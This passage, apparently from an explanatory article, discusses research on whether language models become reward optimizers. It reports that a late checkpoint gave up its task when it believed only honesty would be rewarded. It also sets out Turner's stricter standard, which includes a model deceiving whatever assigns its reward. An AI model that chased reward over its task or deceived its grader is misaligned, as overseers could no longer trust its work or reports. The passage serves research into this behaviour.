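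The honesty experiment nevertheless comes fairly close to Turner's original definition of a reward optimizer. When the late checkpoint believed that only honesty would earn reward, it usually gave up the task. The documents may have contributed by bringing honesty to mind, and the researchers suspect some such effect. Turner has since set a stricter standard for a reward optimizer that arises from ordinary reinforcement. Such a system must choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, and must try to influence the reward signal, for example by deceiving whatever assigns it. Højmark and colleagues' results don't meet that standard, because the experiments tested whether models do what they believe the grader rewards, not whether they try to take control of the reward.
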